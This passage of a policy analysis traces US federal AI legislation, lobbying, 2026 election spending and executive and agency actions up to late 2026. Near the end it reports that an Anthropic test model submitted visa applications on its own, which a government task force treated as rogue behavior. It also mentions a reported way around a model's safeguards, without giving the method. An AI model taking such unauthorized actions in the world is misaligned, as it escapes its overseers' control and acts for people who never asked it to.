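The newer companies also have other priorities. From April through June 2026, for example, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). None of these three obviously covers algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring tool that ranks women below men.

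### What business wanted instead

The Chamber has not opposed all AI regulation. In March 2023 a commission it had set up called for risk-based rules, but also told lawmakers to check first what existing laws covered. The Chamber was firmer on privacy, opposing the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022 because the bill let people sue and left too many state laws in force. TechNet, which represents technology executives, also wanted a national privacy law that overrode state laws and left enforcement to officials.

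BSA The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Workday, published a framework in 2021 for finding and reducing bias in AI, with impact assessments at its center. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, told a Senate Commerce subcommittee in September 2023 that Congress should require companies to assess high-risk uses of AI. IBM had asked another Senate panel for much the same thing that May.

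Companies that sell software to other businesses have practical reasons to take this position. A bank or hospital may hesitate to buy a decision tool if it can't tell whether the tool is fair, and a standard assessment would reassure it. A legal duty to assess products would also give vendors that already test theirs an edge over those that don't. Two smaller companies that endorsed the 2022 bill, Credo AI and Parity AI, stood to gain more directly because they sold services for checking AI systems.

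BSA supported assessments but not every part of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It wanted a national standard, while the bill kept all state laws in force. BSA also wanted separate duties for companies that develop a system and those that use it, often called deployers.

Developers argue that only the deployer knows how its staff use a tool and on whom. An employer, for example, might take a product meant to sort applications and use it to reject everyone below a certain score. Deployers reply that they cannot inspect a vendor's model or its training data. Both arguments have merit, but each side also benefits if the other carries more of the liability. The 2022 rewrite gave duties to both but did not divide them clearly, so both had reason to object.

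Banks had less at stake in this bill because the FTC has no authority over them. They lobbied harder on privacy bills, asking Congress to exempt institutions already covered by a 1999 financial privacy law. Employers wanted those bills to exclude employee data.

### What the bill's supporters wanted

Civil rights and consumer groups mostly wanted more than the bill offered. Before the first version appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had urged Congress to require "Algorithmic Fairness Assessments" before organizations adopted automated decision tools (EPIC, *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*, 2019). The 2019 bill came close to requiring this for new systems.

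Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the consumer group U.S. PIRG endorsed the 2022 version. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law later wrote its own model bill, which went beyond assessments to ban discrimination by algorithm and let people sue. Unions also wanted limits on software that monitors, schedules or disciplines workers, and a right to bargain over its use.

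Civil rights groups and the software companies could in principle have made a deal, since both accepted mandatory assessments. The civil rights groups would have had to accept limits on state law, as many did in 2022 when they supported the privacy bill. They could not offer the same trade on Wyden and Clarke's bill unless its sponsors gave up the clause protecting state laws.

### The election money of 2026

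AI companies and their investors also began spending heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, campaigned for light national rules in place of state AI laws. Much of its money came from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. A rival network, Public First, supported stronger regulation and was founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party.

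Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's political arm (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Its donations show that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was exaggerating when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt rivals. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle quoted, said a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Whether it does depends on the rule. A fixed cost that applies to everyone favors a rich company over a small one, but a rule that exempts small companies favors them instead. A company can also want a rule for both commercial and public-spirited reasons, and we can't tell from its donations how much each reason matters.

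The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) of Sledge's tracking for The Intercept (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). About two-fifths of that, $21.3 million, went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost that race in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future had attacked Bores, while groups with ties to Anthropic had spent about $10 million supporting him. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

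Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, so the direct figures may be incomplete. A watchdog group says this routing violated disclosure rules.

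The AI super PACs' largest general election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The cryptocurrency industry also spent heavily, and reports often combine its super PACs with the AI ones, for a total of $250 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was probably crypto money, since the AI networks had spent so little on contested races a week earlier.

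The groups could still report a good overall record. White (2026) explained in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they won every race in which their candidate was already certain to win. A high win rate is weak evidence of influence if most of the seats were safe.

The defeats don't prove that the spending failed either, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever funded them. A super PAC may also influence members who never face its ads. A House member who saw $21.3 million go into a single primary might hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, or might conclude that the issue is worth campaigning on. Election results don't show which of these reactions members had.

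### Does lobbying change what Congress does?

The best evidence on lobbying in general is more than twenty years old. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues from 1999 through 2002. They reviewed 20,000 lobbying reports and interviewed more than 300 people working on the issues, including lobbyists, officials and congressional staff (Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*). They compared each side's resources with the policy outcome.

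About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Business groups had more money and lobbyists than their opponents, but these advantages had little relation to who won, according to a Cato Institute review. The strongest advantage was defending existing policy, because opponents of a new law can block it by winning at any one stage.

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006), in an earlier paper on the same issues, also found that defenders of existing policy engaged in far fewer lobbying activities than people trying to change it. A lobbyist who opposed Clarke's bill had little reason to run ads or bring executives to Washington while a subcommittee took no action on it. Little visible lobbying against a bill is therefore weak evidence that businesses did not mind it.

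The study does not rule out that money does harm, because existing policy partly reflects the lobbying of earlier decades, and a wealthy group may already have most of what it wants. Money also helps determine which subjects Congress considers. The researchers found that issues affecting the poor were largely missing from the agenda. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had sponsors and advocacy groups behind it, but rejected job and loan applicants have no large lobby of their own.

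Another political scientist, Martin Gilens, found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups do help predict whether the government adopts a policy. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argued that both findings can be true. When many groups spend on both sides of an issue, their spending largely cancels out, but a few established groups still tend to get what they want. The Chamber of Commerce would be one of those groups under almost any definition.

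Most research on AI lobbying describes how companies seek influence but doesn't measure how much they get. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, of whom 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence and 13 named direct advocacy. An expert can describe these channels and still not know whether a particular bill would have passed without industry influence.

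### What is documented, and what is a guess

A few documented changes to bills match what lobby groups wanted. The clearest example is the 2022 privacy bill's exclusion of job application data, which the HR Policy Association had long sought. Members of Congress may have had their own reasons, but the employers' requests probably played a part.

It is harder to tell why the House committee canceled its markup of the American Privacy Rights Act in June 2024, on the day it was due. Civil rights groups had asked it to cancel, but House Republican leaders also objected to the bill. The leaders had far more power over a Republican chair, so their objections probably mattered more.

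The Algorithmic Accountability Act has no comparable change to explain, since no committee ever amended it or scheduled a vote. Blaming lobbyists for the bill's failure therefore means inferring their influence from how much they spent and what they wanted. That inference is reasonable for Republicans, whose positions on lawsuits and state laws were very close to the Chamber's. But many Republicans have long opposed new business regulation on principle, so their agreement with the Chamber doesn't show that lobbying changed their minds.

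Lobbying money does not guarantee companies the policy they want. Federal preemption of state AI laws was one of the main subjects of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it. This time the companies were asking for a new law, which gave the advantage to opponents defending the status quo.

Business lobbying also does not appear to have been the main obstacle to the 2022 privacy bill. The bill passed its House committee almost unanimously despite the Chamber's opposition, and lobbying by California officials did the most to keep it off the House floor.

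## Which AI bills did Congress pass, and what set them apart?

Congress passed AI laws during the years it ignored the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The main ones from 2020 to 2022 fund research or govern how federal agencies use AI, and they require almost nothing of private companies. By contrast, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires websites to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. All of these laws had sponsors from both parties, and all but the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed as part of much larger bills.

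### Research money and rules for agencies

U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), which became law on January 1, 2021, requires the president to run a ten-year program of AI research, education and international cooperation. A White House office coordinates the program, and a committee of outside experts gives advice, including on bias in police use of AI. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021), the defense act that contained the initiative act provided for $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, $1.2 billion for AI research at the Department of Energy and $400 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

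The defense act also directed NIST to support technical standards for detecting bias in training data and applications, and to work with companies and others to develop a framework for managing AI risks. Congress had legislated on biased software less than two years after Wyden and Clarke introduced their first bill. But the framework is voluntary, so employers don't have to use it to check their résumé-ranking software.

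The Initiative Act began as a bipartisan House Science Committee bill. By July 2020 the House had added it to the annual defense authorization bill as a separate division after the military ones (Congressional Record (2020)). The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent. The Computing Research Association was unsure whether the act would survive negotiations between the chambers (CRA's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020)), but the negotiators kept it.

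President Trump then vetoed the defense bill. He cited the renaming of military bases and a law that shields online platforms from liability, according to U.S. Medicine's *Senate Overrides Trump Veto for First Time*. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. These votes are poor evidence of support for the AI provisions, because members were deciding on a $740 billion military bill. Sponsors like to attach their proposals to the annual defense bill because it almost always passes. CSET's *Legislative Roundup* (2020) noted that Congress had enacted a defense bill in each of the previous 59 years.

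The *AI in Government Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020) is closer in subject to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, though it applies only to federal agencies. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to send agencies guidance on using AI, including best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following the guidance, or a statement that it did not use AI or expect to. The law also created a center of AI expertise in the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, but only for five years.

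Members of both parties presented the AI in Government Act mainly as a way to make government work better. In the House debate, Republican Michael Cloud cited an estimate that automation could save up to $41 billion a year and praised the bill's oversight of agencies. Nobody spoke against it, and the House passed it in September 2020 without a recorded vote (Congressional Record, *AI in Government Act of 2020*, 2020). Its Senate leaders included Republicans Rob Portman and Cory Gardner and Democrat Kamala Harris.

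Congress then put the text into a year-end spending and pandemic relief act. The Senate passed the act 92 to 6, according to the Congressional Record (2020). The House voted on it in two parts, and the part with the AI provisions passed 359 to 53, according to the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Daily Floor Review* (2020). Trump signed the act on December 27.

OMB released the guidance on March 28, 2024, two and a half years after its September 2021 deadline (AHIMA's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum* (2024)). The memo included minimum safeguards for AI uses that affect people's rights or safety. When a commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that lacked the safeguards, OMB (2024) cited the AI in Government Act as part of its authority. The act, which had passed as a modest efficiency measure, gave officials a basis for binding rules that applied only to the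 government.

Other defense acts contain AI provisions. The fiscal year 2019 act created the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, and supplied the definition of AI that the AI in Government Act uses. The fiscal year 2023 act, which passed the House 350 to 80 and the Senate 83 to 11, included the Advancing American AI Act, sponsored by Democrat Gary Peters and Portman. Their bill requires most agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI and, in the text published by govinfo, directs OMB to consider the commission's recommendations when writing its guidance.

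### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. If the person is an adult, the publication must also cause harm or be intended to, according to Congress Docket (2025). Sites that host users' content must let victims request removal and must take the images down within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal duty, which began in May 2026.

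The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in December 2024, but it expired when the House did not act on it in time. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the version that became law in January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Trump signed it on May 19.

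FastDemocracy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists as cosponsors both Cory Booker, a lead sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate committee when the first version of Booker's bill stalled there. So at least some members who disagreed about regulating algorithms could agree on a new duty for technology companies.

One reason was that victims could tell Congress how they had been harmed. The campaign for the law began with teenagers whose classmates or others had made fake nude pictures of them, and TIME (2025) reported that some advocates considered it a model of how Congress should respond to people in trouble. A girl who finds such a picture knows that someone has harmed her, but a rejected job applicant usually has no such evidence, so Booker's bill has few people who can testify that an algorithm harmed them.

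The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires less of companies. A website can wait for a complaint and then deal with particular images, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act would make a company look for harm that nobody has reported. More than 100 organizations, including technology companies, endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to NACo's *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act never had such broad support from business.

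The bill also had unusually powerful supporters. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, so he could schedule the bill there himself, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. With only one such law, there is no way to tell how much each of these advantages helped it pass.

### What Congress had passed by 2026

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was still the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) on August 3, 2026. The tracker covers selected AI bills in the current Congress, so it could miss a minor law or a provision inside a larger one. Several bills in it had passed one chamber:

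- The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, passed the Senate in January.
- Two bills to help small businesses learn to use AI passed the House the same month.
- A children's online safety package with rules for chatbots passed the House in June.

Prospects for binding safety rules improved little in the fall of 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

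### The closed forums of 2023

The Senate's most ambitious attempt at broad AI legislation produced a policy roadmap instead of a law. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, said he wanted a bipartisan framework for AI. That fall he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates. Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published the roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense AI funding and left most regulatory questions to the committees.

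Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected to the closed meetings in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that the secrecy helped sink the legislation that followed, because the press and public did not learn enough about the proposals or why they were needed. They list bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI and personal data that failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

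The secrecy probably mattered less than they suggest. Senate committees also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including those where IBM and BSA, a software trade group, endorsed mandatory assessments. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 failed despite public hearings. The forums may have done more damage by taking up time, since the roadmap appeared less than six months before a national election and the committees still had to agree on the rules.

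### Two bills on the same subject, and one that only sounds like it

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023 came closer to being a bipartisan alternative to Wyden's bill. Its lead sponsors were John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, and Klobuchar. It would have required companies to report on AI systems intended for decisions about housing, jobs, credit and similar matters if the systems posed a significant risk to people's rights or safety. Companies with systems in a higher-risk category would have had to assess the risks and certify compliance with federal standards. The Commerce Department would have been in charge instead of the FTC.

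So at least some senior Republicans would accept mandatory reports on the kinds of decisions the Algorithmic Accountability Act covers. Thune and Klobuchar's bill was narrower and focused more on research and standards, but it too failed to become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The AI Civil Rights Act, by contrast, would ban algorithmic discrimination, giving civil rights groups much of what they found missing from Clarke's other bill. But it would also allow private lawsuits, which Republicans and business groups oppose most. Senator Edward Markey first introduced the act in 2024, and he and Clarke, both Democrats, reintroduced it in 2025. Steptoe recorded no progress beyond its introduction.

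The Algorithm Accountability Act of 2025, by Republican John Curtis and Democrat Mark Kelly, is separate from these bills despite its similar name. It concerns social media platforms' liability for harm linked to their recommendation algorithms and does not require impact assessments of hiring or lending software.

### Eight bills compared

In the table below, a bill has an identifiable victim if the people it protects usually know when they have been harmed. A must-pass bill is one Congress can hardly avoid enacting, such as the defense authorization or a large spending act.

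| Bill | Sponsors from both parties | New duties on private firms | Identifiable victim | Inside a must-pass bill | Overrides stronger state laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Law, 2021 |
| AI in Government Act | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Law, 2020 |
| Advancing American AI Act | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Law, 2022 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Yes, narrow | Yes | No | No | Law, 2025 |
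| DEFIANCE Act | Yes | No, mainly makes individuals liable | Yes | No | No | Passed the Senate, 2026 |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Yes | Yes, broad | Rarely | No | Mostly | Passed a House committee, 2022 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | No | Yes, broad | Rarely | No | No | No committee vote |
| AI Civil Rights Act | No | Yes, broad | Rarely | No | No | Introduced |

All four laws had sponsors from both parties, as did two of the four bills that failed. Chance could easily produce this pattern. If sponsorship had no effect, the two one-party bills would be equally likely to be any two of the eight. Of the 28 possible pairs, 6 consist of two failed bills, so the pattern would appear about 21% of the time. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because the eight bills are not a random sample.

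Other bills suggest that support from both parties helps but is not enough. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Durbin sponsor a bill that would make AI companies liable for harm, and Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsor another that would require chatbots to check users' ages. Neither had passed a chamber by August 2026, according to Steptoe. The Kids Online Safety Act had sponsors from both parties and addressed harms to highly sympathetic victims. A package containing it passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in July 2024 but died in the House.

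The must-pass column better separates the bills that became law from those that didn't. All three bills included in a must-pass bill became law, which would happen by chance only about 7% of the time (4 of 56 possible sets of three). But this comparison is partly circular, because the table counts a bill as included only if the negotiators kept it in, and by then it was almost certain to become law. A fairer test would include every proposal that members tried to attach to a must-pass bill.

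Some of those attempts fail. In December 2025, supporters of a federal block on state AI laws tried to add it to the defense bill, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Negotiators can remove a provision that threatens the rest of the package, so this route mostly helps proposals that few members strongly oppose. The next defense bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

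The table offers little evidence on preemption. None of the four laws overrides stronger state laws, but three of them barely regulate private companies, so there was little state regulation to override. The privacy bill, which would override state laws, got further than the two broad bills that would not. It also had Republican sponsors, partly because of preemption.

The factors in the columns also affect one another. A bill that gives agencies money or advice is more likely to attract both parties and is easier to fit into a spending or defense act. Bipartisan support and a must-pass vehicle may therefore result partly from requiring little of companies, rather than being separate reasons that bills passed. The Thune and Klobuchar bill is some evidence against this, because it proposed real duties and still had sponsors from both parties, though it did not pass.

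The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only direct precedent for regulating companies. It addressed a narrow kind of harm that victims could see, with a remedy that technology companies were willing to support. Congress has not yet passed a law that broadly requires companies to study their AI systems, so there is no successful example to compare with the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

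## What did presidents and agencies do without a statute, and did it last?

President Biden's administration required impact assessments without waiting for Congress, but only from federal agencies. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term. His administration kept a version of the assessments but largely stopped enforcing the rules against unintentional discrimination. By late 2026 it was using voluntary agreements and an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes to influence when companies could release frontier models.

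### Biden's blueprint, promises and order

In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. Its five principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, provide notice and an explanation, and give people a way to reach a human. The Blueprint defined an automated system in almost the same words as the 2022 Algorithmic Accountability Act, and it called for impact assessments to be public wherever possible.

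The administration then asked AI companies for voluntary safety commitments. Seven companies made them in July 2023 and eight more did in September. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Public evidence through 2024 suggests that some companies kept most of their commitments and others kept very few.

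Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave instructions to officials. For example, it told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when using AI to hire, and told the housing department to explain how existing law applied to tenant screening.

Two parts of the order targeted companies. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. He also used a law on economic emergencies to call for rules requiring cloud computing companies to report on certain foreign customers. Commerce proposed detailed rules for both but finished neither before Biden left office.

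### Impact assessments for the government

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo of March 2024 resembled the Algorithmic Accountability Act much more closely. It gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to put safeguards in place for software that affected people's rights or safety, or to stop using it.

Under the memo, an agency that used software to flag benefit claims for possible fraud had to document the software's purpose, expected benefits and risks, check whether the data suited the task, and test the software in realistic conditions. It also had to look for unequal results between groups, consult the people affected, and notify claimants when the software contributed to a decision against them. Senior officials could waive individual requirements, and the memo did not cover intelligence agencies.

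These tasks resemble the bill's thirteen, but the memo was stricter in one respect. It required an agency to stop using software if the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, whereas the bill would often let a lender that could not close a gap between groups keep its software if it justified the harm in writing.

The memo also covered federal agencies, which the bill left out. It could not help someone whom a private employer or lender had rejected.

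### Why an order binds agencies but not companies

The president runs the executive branch, so an executive order can tell officials how to use the powers Congress has given them. Companies are not part of that branch, and an order can bind them only if the Constitution or a statute authorizes it. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither authorized the seizure.

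The same limit applies to AI. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued that Trump could not lawfully have used his June 2026 order to require companies to get licenses for their models. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

Presidents can influence companies through government purchasing, because a company that wants a federal contract must accept its terms. In 1965, President Johnson used this power to issue an order banning job discrimination by contractors. The Labor Department relied on that order in 2024 when it published the advice on AI hiring tools that Biden had requested. Trump revoked Johnson's order on January 21, 2025. It had lasted almost 60 years only because no earlier president had chosen to revoke it.

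### What the FTC could do to Rite Aid

The FTC can impose duties on a company under its existing powers, but it has to build a case first. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid's software compared shoppers with images of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. They searched an 11-year-old girl after one false match. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

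Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to settle. The settlement barred it from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. Before using another automated system that identified people by their bodies or voices, Rite Aid would have to assess the risks in writing, including the risk of errors linked to race or sex. It would then have to test the system at least once a year and shut it down if it could not control the harm. For this one kind of software, the settlement imposed much the same duties that the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have.

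But the settlement applied only to Rite Aid, so it placed no new duties on rivals using the same software. It came more than three years after the company had stopped using the system, and it included no fine. The FTC also had to show substantial injury, which is easier when employees search a child in a store than when software ranks an applicant 400th. The order was to last 20 years, but Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

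The agency had also considered a rule for all companies. In August 2022 it asked for public comment on possible limits on commercial surveillance and algorithmic discrimination. It would have had to use the slow procedure Congress imposed in 1975, and it never published a draft rule.

A later commission can also undo an FTC order. In December 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency cited the Trump administration's AI policy.

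### What Trump repealed and what he kept

Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, soon took down its online guidance on testing hiring software.

OMB's memo lasted until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with one that put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. The new memo kept the chief AI officers, the public inventories and minimum safeguards for what it called "high-impact" uses. Agencies still had to test such systems before use, write impact assessments, monitor the results and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply.

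The new memo dropped the separate requirements that agencies check for unequal results between groups, notify people of decisions against them and let them opt out where practicable. The impact assessment still covered effects on civil rights, but agencies had more freedom to decide how closely to examine them.

Statutes partly explain what survived. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue and update guidance, and the Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories. Neither law requires impact assessments, so the administration kept those by choice, and a future president could drop them without Congress's approval.

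### The order against disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover unintentional discrimination. He argued in the order that these rules push employers to consider race in order to avoid lawsuits. Supporters of the rules reply that unjustified barriers can exclude people even when nobody intends them to.

Several agencies acted on the order. The EEOC gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its lending rules. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

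The order could not change the statutes, and the doctrine's legal basis differs by statute. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main job discrimination law. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. In lending, the doctrine depends more on agency rules, so officials can weaken it without new legislation. Workers can still bring their own Title VII suits after the EEOC closes a complaint, but they must find a lawyer and gather the evidence themselves.

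The change also makes impact assessments less useful for federal enforcement. If a lender's report to the FTC showed that its software approved Black applicants at 0.7 times the rate of white applicants, federal officials would now be unlikely to bring a case on that evidence alone. The Algorithmic Accountability Act relied on other laws to decide whether such a gap was illegal, and an administration can choose not to enforce those laws. In December 2025, Trump signed another order, aimed at state AI laws.

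### Frontier models and the export letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Trump responded on June 2 with an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order describes this framework as voluntary and says that nothing in the section creating it authorizes mandatory licensing.

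Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department told the company in a confidential letter to deny access to foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. A report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards had apparently prompted the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

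The letter was binding, but its legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can require a license before a company "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review argued that Fable's users receive answers, not the model's code or internal parameters. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can partly copy a model by training their own on its answers. But the letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it restricted access for foreigners from every country. A lawsuit challenging the letter followed on June 23.

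OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received clearance for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The liberal think tank argued that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the result as an involuntary approval system. The timing supports this view, though OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

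The administration finished its detailed framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the government applied the same rules to every company.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

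In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but that phrase has no legal effect.

The president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on October 4. It first told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The State Department said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that delayed reports would "not be tolerated", but Congress has given the group no power to punish companies.

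The accord had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made dated commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

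Using outside auditors goes further than the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which lets companies assess themselves. But the pledges remain voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract with one.

### The FTC investigation

Anthropic and OpenAI have less choice about the FTC's investigation. The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies must respond, though they can challenge the demands. If a company refuses, the FTC needs a court order to make it comply.

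The FTC's authority comes from the same ban on unfair or deceptive practices that it used against Rite Aid. Enforcing it could lead to an order requiring a company to test or change its models, but the agency would first have to show that the company had broken the law. Voluntary promises may also matter, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception if it misled consumers in a way that affected their choices.

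The two efforts also overlap. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so companies deciding whether to cooperate with the task force know that one of its leaders also runs an agency that can investigate them.

| Action | Binding on companies? | Legal authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bill of Rights blueprint, 2022 | No | None | Abandoned in 2025 |
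| Reports on large models, 2023 | Yes | Defense Production Act | Revoked in 2025 |
| Rite Aid settlement, 2023 | Yes, but only on Rite Aid | Ban on unfair practices | Stores closed in 2025 |
| OMB memo, 2024 | No, on agencies only | Control of agencies and the AI in Government Act | Replaced in 2025, with assessments kept |
| Disparate-impact order, 2025 | No, on agencies only | Control of agencies | Agencies reduced enforcement |
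| Testing before release, 2026 | Not formally | No specific statute cited | Framework unpublished as of October |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Export controls, disputed | Models withdrawn, lawsuit filed |
| Accord and auditor deadlines, 2026 | No | None | First deadlines on December 31 |
| FTC investigation, 2026 | Yes, companies must respond | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Continuing |

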